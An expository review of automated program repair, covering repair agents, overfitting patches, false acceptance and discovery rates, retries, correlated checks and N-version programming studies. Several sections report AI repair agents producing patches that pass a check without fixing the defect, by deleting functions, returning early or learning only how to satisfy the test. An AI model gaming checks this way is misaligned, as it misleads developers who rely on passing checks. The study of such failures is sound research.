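# Automated code repair judged by the check that found the problem

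## How automated repair works and what counts as a correct fix

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. A repair system takes a faulty program and a criterion of correct behavior, and searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes the program meet the criterion. The criterion is almost always incomplete because few programs come with a full formal statement of what they should do. The system instead works from the available evidence of a problem, such as a failing test, a warning from a tool that inspects the code, or an input that crashes the program. The test or tool that reported the problem is the detector.

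Many recent repair systems are repair agents, which are AI systems built around a large language model. A repair agent reads the detector's report, edits the code, runs tools and tries again until it submits a patch. The easiest way to decide whether to accept the patch is to run the detector again.

### The repair loop

*Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) presents the core of the process in a few lines of pseudocode, which take a candidate patch, validate it against the criterion, and stop if it succeeds or try the next one if it fails. Researchers call this generate-and-validate repair.

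After the detector reports a problem, the repair system works out which code to change, a task known as fault localization. The classic method runs the tests, records which lines each one executes, and ranks the lines by how closely their execution correlates with failure. The system then writes a candidate patch for a suspect line, applies it and runs its checks. According to *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), the usual checks for a security flaw are to compile the patched program, try to reproduce the flaw, and run the program's own tests to see whether it still works. If a check fails, the system tries again, often using the error output as a guide. It submits the patch once every check passes.

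Localization is hard because a problem often shows up far from where it starts. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one function stores a user's text in a field and another pastes that field into a database query. The analysis tool flagged the variable that holds the query, since an attacker could insert database commands into it, but the repair belongs at the field, where the untrusted text comes in. The alert's only link between the two places was an abstract trace, which was too coarse for a language model to use.

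*RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) turns a general-purpose language model into a repair agent by giving it 14 tools, for jobs such as reading a range of lines, searching the code, applying a patch and running the tests. In each cycle, the system sends the model a prompt, extracts a command from the reply, runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. A state machine limits which tools are available at any moment. The agent first collects information about the bug. Once it has written down a hypothesis about the cause, it gathers material for a fix. Then it tries fixes, and the system runs the tests after each one. The agent can go back and revise its hypothesis at any point. The run ends when the agent issues a command that declares success or has used up its budget, which is 40 cycles by default.

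### From genetic search to agents

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes GenProg, one of the best-known early systems. GenProg keeps a population of variants of the faulty program and creates new ones by mutation and crossover. Mutation deletes a statement, swaps it for another, or inserts another after it. Crossover joins the first part of one variant to the second part of another. GenProg copies every statement it adds from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar one somewhere else. Each variant's score is a weighted sum of the tests it passes, and the search stops at the first variant that passes them all.

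Other groups replaced random search with reasoning. SemFix, for example, ranked suspicious statements and then constructed the repair using program synthesis and symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of concrete values (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). A third line of work extracted reusable rules from developers' past fixes.

Later repair systems used language models. The first of these gave a model the buggy code once and accepted its output. Subsequent ones, such as ChatRepair, fed test failures back to the model and prompted it again. Their designers still fixed the order of the steps in advance. Agentless, for example, always localizes the bug, then repairs it, then validates the fix.

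Unlike other repair systems, an agent controls the order of the repair steps. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 66 systems by what mainly provides the ability to repair and controls the loop: a model trained specially for repair, the prompt, a workflow set by a designer, or the model's own choices at run time. Only systems in the last group count as agentic. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) adds that an agent can use external tools, such as compilers, debuggers and test runners, to change its environment.

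Designers disagree about how much tooling an agent needs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents from the same developers at opposite ends of the range. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing, searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has it use ordinary shell commands.

Methods of searching for a fix have changed much more than the evidence for when to stop. GenProg stopped when all its tests passed, and passing tests are still a present-day agent's main evidence that a change works.

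### Trigger, diagnosis and judge

A detector can play three roles in the repair loop. It is the trigger when its report starts the repair, a source of the diagnosis when the system uses it to work out what is wrong, and the judge when the system reruns it on the patched program to decide whether the patch worked.

PatchIsland, which Kim and colleagues entered in a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, uses the same crash at three stages of a repair. A fuzzer, a program that bombards a target with mutated inputs, finds an input that crashes the target, and the crash report opens a repair job. The system then uses the crash log to locate the fault. After an agent writes a patch, the system runs the patched program on the crashing input to see whether it still crashes. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 tools for repairing vulnerabilities, notes that such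 tools often work similarly, taking a single exploit as input and using it both to trigger the vulnerability and to validate the patch.

Failing tests also hold a good deal of diagnostic information. Smytzek and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return the median of three numbers. Statistical localization ranks one line as most suspicious, but a passing test also executes that line. The failing run differs because y is smaller than x when it reaches the line. Their tool, Forecast, compares passing and failing runs, extracts conditions like this one, and adds them to the agent's bug report.

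Forecast gave hints to five agents working on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. With the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of issues resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9%. The gain disappeared when agents received the conditions from a different issue, so the content of the hint matters. But Forecast drew its hints from the benchmark's developer tests, and SWE-bench also grades patches by running developer tests. Some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the grading tests rather than better patches.

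In software testing, an oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program behaves correctly. Oracle reuse means judging a repair by the same evidence that guided it. Passing the check is then weaker evidence that the repair is correct, because the search continues until the check passes, so any patch it returns will pass.

Some repairs begin without a detector that anyone can rerun. On SWE-bench, the agent receives an issue report in plain language and must write or choose its own checks. Xu and Wu (2026) describe a hypothetical failure in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*. An agent must fix a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales, the regional conventions for writing dates. It edits the routine and writes a test that checks that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the original code, so it provides no evidence about whether the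 edit fixed the locale bug.

### What tests, analyzers and crashes observe

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) explains that a repair has to keep the behavior that passing tests record and change the behavior that failing tests identify. The tests don't show how the program behaves on other inputs.

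Gao and colleagues describe a function that should copy n characters from one buffer to another and return the number copied. It writes past the end of a buffer when n is too large. The function has three tests, two that pass and one that crashes, and the correct result in all three is 3. A repair tool can satisfy every test by adding the condition `index < 3` to the loop. The patched function then never copies more than three characters, even when there is room for more, and it still overruns a destination that holds only two.

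A static analyzer examines code without running it and reports suspected defects, called alerts. Its rules are general, such as that a program must free the memory it allocates, and don't cover what a particular program is meant to do. In another example from Gao and colleagues, a function allocates a hash map and then tries to allocate a node. If the second allocation fails, the function returns without freeing the map. Infer, an analyzer from Facebook, reports the leak. Freeing the map before the return fixes it. Deleting the map's allocation also clears the alert, but the function then no longer builds the map it was supposed to build. Any product that drafts fixes from analyzer alerts, such as GitHub's autofix feature, could produce the same kind of wrong patch.

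Crashing inputs and exploits form the third family. Fuzzers find many of them with the help of a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops a program when it makes an error such as reading outside a buffer. An input or script that triggers a vulnerability is called a proof-of-concept input, or PoC. Replaying the PoC on a patched program shows whether that input still triggers the vulnerability. A PoC usually has no expected output, so the patched program can return nonsense and still pass if it doesn't crash. While developing PatchIsland, Kim and colleagues saw some agents quickly produce patches that removed a function or made it return early. Such patches often passed the checks on projects with few functional tests.

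### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A patch is plausible if it passes every check the repair system ran. It is correct if it removes the underlying defect and preserves the intended behavior. A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch, because it fits the checks rather than the intended behavior. It may fix only part of the defect, or fix the defect and break something else.

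Papers use different checks to decide whether a patch is "plausible". *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) calls a patch plausible if it produces correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) accepts tests, assertions or known vulnerabilities as evidence, and leaves correctness to manual analysis. Hu and colleagues call a patch plausible once it has passed security validation. Counts of plausible patches from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

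The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning. Smith and colleagues liken the tests that guide a repair to training data, and a second, independent set of tests to held-out data. A patch overfits if it passes all of the first set but fails some of the second. Researchers were slow to adopt this distinction. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers before that study seldom measured correctness and mostly counted patches that passed all the tests.

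Weimer and colleagues had nonetheless introduced their method with a small case of the problem. Their example program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints 55, which is correct, and then loops forever. A variant that prints its second argument and exits passes a test on that input. Given 1071 and 1029, however, the variant prints 1029 instead of 21. Adding the second pair as a test rules the variant out.

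Extra tests of ordinary behavior do not always help. Take a Python function that averages a list:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Return the average of xs, or None if xs is empty."""
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

When the list is empty, `len(xs)` is zero, so the division fails and the program crashes. Patch A changes the divisor to `max(len(xs), 1)`. Patch B adds a line that returns `None` for an empty list.

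| Input | Original | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 4]` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `[]` | crash | 0 | `None` |

Both patches pass when the crash is replayed. They also pass an analyzer that looks for division by zero, as long as it can follow the new condition in patch B. They would pass any number of tests on non-empty lists too, because `max(len(xs), 1)` equals `len(xs)` for those lists. The patches differ only on the empty list that caused the crash, and the right answer for that input is given only in the documentation, not in the crash report. So patch B is correct, and patch A is plausible but overfitting. For some users, patch A is worse than the crash. A program that averages temperature readings and checks for `None` to detect a dead sensor will now record a temperature of zero when a sensor fails.

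Chandramohan and colleagues found much the same thing in a real bug from a Java command-line library. The developers' fix converts text to one numeric type if it contains a decimal point and to another otherwise. The relevant test uses only 4.5, so a generated patch passes even though it returns the decimal type for every number.

When researchers compare a generated patch with the developers' own fix, they use the developers' fix as a reference fix. It is a convenient stand-in for the intended behavior, but a bug can have more than one good repair. Shi and colleagues found that successful repairs sometimes change code that a single reference fix does not change, so a patch can edit different code from the reference and still be correct.

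## Why rerunning the same check says little about the fix

When a detector stops reporting a problem in a patched program, the symptom is gone under the recorded conditions, but the underlying defect may remain. This happened with a vulnerability in plexus-utils, a Java library used throughout the Maven build system. The library unpacked archives without checking where each file would land, so an entry named `../escape.txt` ended up outside the target directory. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes how the developers fixed this in 2016 by rejecting any file whose full path did not start with the path of the target directory. The fix blocks the reported entry, but it only compares characters. If the target is `/tmp/x/target`, a file bound for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` still gets through because its path starts with the same characters. The developers closed that gap more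 than nine years later by adding a path separator to the comparison.

Even the narrow conclusion that the symptom is gone depends on a valid run. A program won't crash on the PoC if it fails to build or times out before reaching the faulty code. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore record three outcomes (reproduced, blocked and inconclusive) and do not count an inconclusive run as a fix. They also require each PoC to trigger the vulnerability on the original program first, because otherwise a broken test setup could be mistaken for a successful repair.

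A patch that fails a valid rerun is almost certainly wrong, so the rerun is a good way to discard bad patches. How strongly a pass suggests that a patch is correct depends on how often the agent writes correct patches and how often wrong ones pass.

### The probability that an accepted patch is correct

Let p be the share of candidate patches that are correct. Let f be the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the check accepts. Assume that correct patches always pass. Then correct patches that pass make up a share p of all candidates, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − p)f. The probability that a passing patch is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

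**P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)**

With the invented values p = 0.4 and f = 0.5, an agent that tries each of 100 problems once writes 40 correct patches and 60 wrong ones. The check accepts all 40 correct patches and 30 of the wrong ones, so 40 of the 70 accepted patches, or 57%, are correct. The other 43% are wrong, and this share is called the false discovery rate.

A developer deciding whether to merge a patch needs to know the false discovery rate, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. This rate depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the quality of the check. If the same check screens patches from an agent that is right only 10% of the time, it accepts 10 correct patches and 45 wrong ones, and the false discovery rate rises to 82%.

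The pass rate doesn't show how many repairs are correct either. If a check accepts 70 of 100 patches, all 70 could be correct, or none. *RoboBugBench* (2026) tests models on bugs in real robot software. Its check accepts between 24.2% and 36.4% of the models' repairs, but it also accepts patches that the researchers deliberately wrote to suppress a failure without repairing the defect. The paper concludes that the check alone cannot bound how many of the accepted repairs only suppress the failure.

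A check's false acceptance rate, f, also depends on which model wrote the programs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculated f for the original tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, using published records of which programs passed those tests and which passed a much larger set. Across 17 mostly older models, f ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs are often plainly broken, while a strong model's are often nearly correct.

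In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. A stronger model can still have a higher false acceptance rate, because this finding is about the false discovery rate, which also depends on p. Suppose Vicuna-7B writes 10% of its programs correctly and GPT-4o 85% (again, invented shares). With the measured false acceptance rates, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be correct, against 95% of GPT-4o's. So a stronger model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often, while its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's patches is therefore weak evidence of another model's rate.

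### Retries and feedback

Repair agents usually try again after a failed attempt. In the running example, 30 of the 100 problems have no accepted patch after the first round. Suppose the system keeps drawing new, independent candidates for each of these problems until one passes.

| Tries allowed | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
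| 2 | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| No limit | about 57 | about 43 | 0 |

The ratio of correct to wrong patches stays at four to three throughout. Retrying fixes 17 more problems, but it also produces wrong patches for 13 others that the system would otherwise have reported as failures.

Iyengar proves a general version. Let s be the chance that a single candidate passes, and a the chance that it passes and is correct. After up to N tries, the chance of ending up with a correct patch is

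**(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

The second factor, the chance that at least one patch passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, doesn't change with N. When correct patches always pass, a/s equals p / (p + (1 − p)f), so more tries can raise the success rate toward that value but not above it.

This assumes that all problems are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the problems are easy, with 70% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct, while f stays at 0.5. One try on each still gives 40 correct and 30 wrong patches. But retrying until everything passes now gives about 50 correct and 50 wrong, because the hard problems use up most of the retries and mostly yield wrong patches.

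Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval. They gave a system one point for each correct program it accepted, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and looked for the number of tries that gave the highest score. The best number was often five or fewer, even though they didn't subtract anything for computing time. For some weak models it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was more than one point.

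Assuming independent draws is also optimistic, because a repair agent usually reads the error output and edits its patch until the check passes. If the agent learns from this feedback only how to satisfy the check, f approaches 1. Nearly every wrong patch then passes, and the share of accepted patches that are correct falls back to p, or 40%, so a pass is no longer evidence that a patch is correct.

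Feedback can also help an agent understand the bug, which raises p. If p rose to 0.6 while f rose to 0.9, 63% of accepted patches would be correct, slightly more than without feedback. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger in practice.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on 449 real software issues. One tool wrote a patch for each issue and another wrote a test from the issue's description. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated tests on the first attempt, but 50 of those (22%) failed the benchmark's own evaluation. The model then revised the remaining 220 cases using the test failures, which produced 22 more passes. Of these, 14 (64%) failed the evaluation.

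The jump from 22% to 64% probably overstates the harm done by feedback, since the 220 remaining issues were likely harder. Still, most of the revisions that passed after feedback were wrong. Hiding the test and telling the model only whether it had passed did not solve the problem, since 8 of the 14 revisions that passed were wrong. The samples are small and the model is old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents.

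### Adding another check

An obvious remedy is to run a different check on the patches that pass. In the earlier example, 70 patches were accepted after one try, 40 of them correct and 30 wrong. Suppose the first check was a crash replay and the second is a new set of tests, which all the correct patches also pass. The outcome then depends on how many of the 30 wrong patches pass the new tests.

| Share of the 30 wrong patches accepted by the new tests | Wrong patches left | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
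|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 93% |
| 60% | 18 | 69% |
| 100% | 30 | 57% |

If the new tests accept 10% of all wrong patches, independently of the crash replay, they accept 3 of these 30, and confidence rises to 93%. If they accept all 30, confidence doesn't change, however many tests there are.

A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary wrong patches can be misleading here. Suppose the new tests accept 18 of the 30 wrong patches that survived the replay, but none of the 30 that the replay had already caught. Their false acceptance rate over all 60 wrong patches is 30%. Someone who assumed the two checks were independent would expect 9 wrong patches to pass both and would put confidence at 82%, but 18 pass both, so the true figure is 69%.

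Two checks are independent in the relevant sense if a wrong patch that passes one is no more likely than other wrong patches to pass the other. Checks with different names or from different companies may not be independent.

Whether adding more language models as judges helps depends on whether they share the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, at least six would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but they did so a third of the time. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls barely helped. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions,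 the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

Tests written by AI can share mistakes with code written by AI. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that generated test suites mirror the error patterns of the models that wrote them, and so miss many bugs typical of human programmers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how a single agent that misreads a specification may write a program and a test that agree but are both wrong.

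Sion and April also tried two ways of separating the tester from the builder, using 46 faults they planted in three small services. A model that started from a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Switching to a model from another provider brought no further gain. The study is better evidence about forgotten cases than about shared misreadings, because the builder's programs were correct before the faults were planted.

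### Separately written programs that failed together

The classic evidence on independence comes from N-version programming, an older idea for making software reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, a system runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

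Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

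The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs would be expected to cause multiple failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

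Four students made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students from different universities shared failures, so having taken the same class can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that ordinary testing removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the common ones.

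The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing. They pointed to their own later study, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong way to measure correlated failure, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for that. They said the critics needed an experiment to support their claim that a stricter process would remove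 the correlation.

By their account, a NASA-led team ran such an analysis on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favored, and again rejected independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published that work in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and their co-authors included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. In 2005 another of the critics still called fault correlation "a debatable topic", in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

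The objectors were right that one small program isn't enough to establish how all software behaves, as Knight and Leveson had already said. Their result refutes the assumption that having different people write each version is enough to make the failures independent, but it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, using the same specification, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from a single geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents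 computed the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but not mistakes that two of them shared.

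Using different models seems to help somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models gained a little over 40% of the reliability it would have added if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

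These experiments were on programs, not checks, but the lesson applies to many checks too. Whoever writes a test has to work out the expected output, which means solving part of the problem the patch had to solve, including the hard parts.

### Does undecidability make overfitting inevitable?

In *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, Al-Bataineh (2026) argues that checks with shared blind spots cannot, in general, be improved until no wrong patch gets through. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Meeting a specification on all inputs is such a property, so no algorithm can correctly sort all patches into right and wrong. Al-Bataineh concludes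 that overfitting is an inherent risk of repair.

In one of Al-Bataineh's examples, a program's loop halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 until the result is 1. A patch can pass tests on the inputs 4 and −5 even though a tool for proving termination can't determine whether the loop always ends.

The theorem holds, but it shows only that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, which is less than the conclusion might suggest. A particular patch may still be easy to prove correct. For the patch from the previous section that returns `None` for an empty list, the proof needs only two cases, an empty list and a non-empty list where the code divides by the true length. Al-Bataineh also lists classes of problems where correctness is decidable, such as code without loops and programs with finitely many possible inputs, and doesn't deny that better checks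 can reduce overfitting. *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (2023) uses formal methods to judge individual patches.

A check can have a false acceptance rate of zero, though Rice's theorem means it will then fail to approve some correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as an example. With f = 0, the formula gives a 100% probability that an accepted patch is correct, whatever p is. However, the patch is guaranteed only to meet the written specification.

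That last condition accounts for a good deal of overfitting, and it is unrelated to undecidability. For example, the patch that returns 0 for an empty list, when the documentation asks for `None`, is trivial to analyze. But the crash report didn't include the right answer, and even a machine that could decide every property of every program would need someone to supply it. Al-Bataineh also puts this kind of case under Rice's theorem, on the ground that no oracle can infer the true intent from tests. But the theorem is about checking a property that someone has already stated. When the evidence doesn't include the intended behavior, the remedy is to find out what it is and write it down.

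Al-Bataineh proposes reporting the share of a program's possible inputs that remains unverified as a measure of overfitting risk. For programs with unlimited inputs, this would be of little use in comparing patches that have only passed tests, because any finite set of tests leaves practically all inputs unverified. A correct patch and a wrong one would get the same score. The false acceptance rate does distinguish between checks, and undecidability doesn't determine whether that rate is 50% or 0.1% for the patches a given agent writes.

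## Tests that both guide and judge the repair

A test suite is a partial specification, since it defines the correct output only for the inputs it contains. An overfitting patch can satisfy it in several ways. It may delete the feature that the failing test exercises, which passes the suite if no other test uses that feature. It may handle the failing input correctly through a rule that is wrong in general. Or it may prevent the failure from being triggered in one way but not in others.

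Smith and colleagues give an example of a wrong rule. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers, and GenProg repaired one student's attempt using six tests:

| Input | Expected median |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 |

The student's median function failed only one of six tests, the input 2, 0, 1. GenProg changed it to return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Among the six tests, only 2, 0, 1 meets that condition, and its third number is the median, so the patched function passes them all. But given 6, 2, 8, the patched function returns 8, while the student's version correctly returned 6. On a separate suite of seven tests, the student's version fails one and the patched version fails two.

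With the same six tests and a different random seed, GenProg also produced a patch that returns the third number only when neither of the others is the median. That patch is correct for every input, but the wrong patch passes the same six tests.

### GenProg's patches re-examined

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source C programs, and AE's developers reported repairs for 54 of the same 105. The developers of RSRepair, which searches at random, reported fixing all 24 defects they tried. Qi and colleagues reran the tests on the patches from all three tools and then analyzed each patch that passed.

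| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but equivalent to a single deletion or early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of GenProg's patches produced wrong outputs on the tests used to validate them, but passed because many of the test scripts never compared outputs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which conventionally signals success. For the PHP language, the script that ran the tests was a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

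Those errors explain why 304 of the 414 patches failed on rerunning, but not why only 5 of the other 110 were correct. Often, the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty check against integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

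Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. They ran it on the same 105 defects with the faulty test scripts corrected. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg's published patches passed for 18 defects and were correct for 2. Kali can't write new logic, yet it found at least as many passing patches and correct patches as each of the three earlier tools. Passing these test suites was therefore poor evidence that a tool could repair programs. Kali's wrong patches were still useful because they often pinpointed the lines that a developer needed to change.

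Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that few of the edits GenProg could make were correct fixes for these defects. Stronger tests can reject wrong patches, but they don't expand the range of edits a tool can make.

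### Repairing with one suite and judging with another

Qi and colleagues judged the patches by analyzing each one. Smith and colleagues instead measured overfitting automatically, using 998 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two test suites of 6 to 10 tests each. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that generated inputs to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

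The researchers ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. They gave each tool a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, and made 20 attempts per version at each size, for 62,240 attempts per tool. They then ran the KLEE suite on every patch that passed the tests the tool had been given. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the KLEE tests.

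That figure is the share of tests that a typical patch passes, not the share of patches that are correct. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the KLEE tests. But when a program passed most of its tests before repair, both tools tended to break more behavior than they fixed.

Trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches left overfitting unchanged, and taking a majority vote among several patches for the same bug brought at most a negligible improvement. The students' own fixes also overfit. They passed the instructor's tests and failed some of the KLEE tests about as often as the tools' patches did, with no statistically significant difference.

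More tests help a repair tool only if their expected outputs are right. The tool UnsatGuided generated extra tests from the program under repair to help guide the patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, report that this reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but improved incomplete fixes in only two cases and made them worse in two others. The buggy program's outputs can show what to preserve, but where those outputs are wrong, a patch has to keep the bug to pass the tests.

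### How rare correct patches are

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches that two tools, SPR and Prophet, could choose from on 69 real defects. Both tools apply a fixed set of edits to suspicious statements. For each defect, Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces by varying the kinds of edit allowed and the number of statements the tool could change.

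For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. So a tool that picked a passing patch at random would rarely pick a correct one, even when one was available.

The ratio was lower for PHP, with only tens of wrong passing patches for each correct one. For three PHP defects, every patch that passed was correct. Long and Rinard attributed the difference to PHP's stronger test suite, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's in the study.

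Allowing more kinds of edit, or edits in more places, made it possible for the tools to generate correct patches for more defects. But they often found fewer correct patches within the 12-hour limit, because they spent more time testing candidates and were more likely to find a wrong patch that passed the tests before a correct one.

Ranking the candidate patches helped a good deal. The tools' standard search spaces contained correct patches for 19 defects. For 11 of them, SPR, which ranks candidates by hand-written rules, reached a correct patch before any wrong one that passed the tests. Prophet, which learned its ranking from past human fixes, did so for 15. Information from outside the test suite made up for much of the suite's weakness. Language models also learn from human code, but they usually propose a few likely edits instead of thousands, so the ratios from this study don't carry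 over to them.

### Visible and hidden tests with language models

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the previous section's experiment with GPT-4o in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues all came from Python projects in TDD-Bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench.

The tool e-Otter++ generated the visible tests, and Agentless, the fixed-workflow system described earlier, wrote the patches. In each run, both used the same model. The hidden tests were the ones the project's developers had written for their own fix. A patch also had to pass older regression tests, which check that existing behavior still works.

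If the patch did not pass the generated test, a refinement loop began. The model read the test's code and output along with the functions the patch had changed, then chose whether to revise the patch or the test. The system kept a revision if it raised a score that gave equal weight to whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how many of the changed lines the test ran. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new, or after 15 rounds.

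| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, wrong by the benchmark's tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further passes after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, wrong by the benchmark's tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Share of all passing patches that were wrong | 25.5% | 35.9% |

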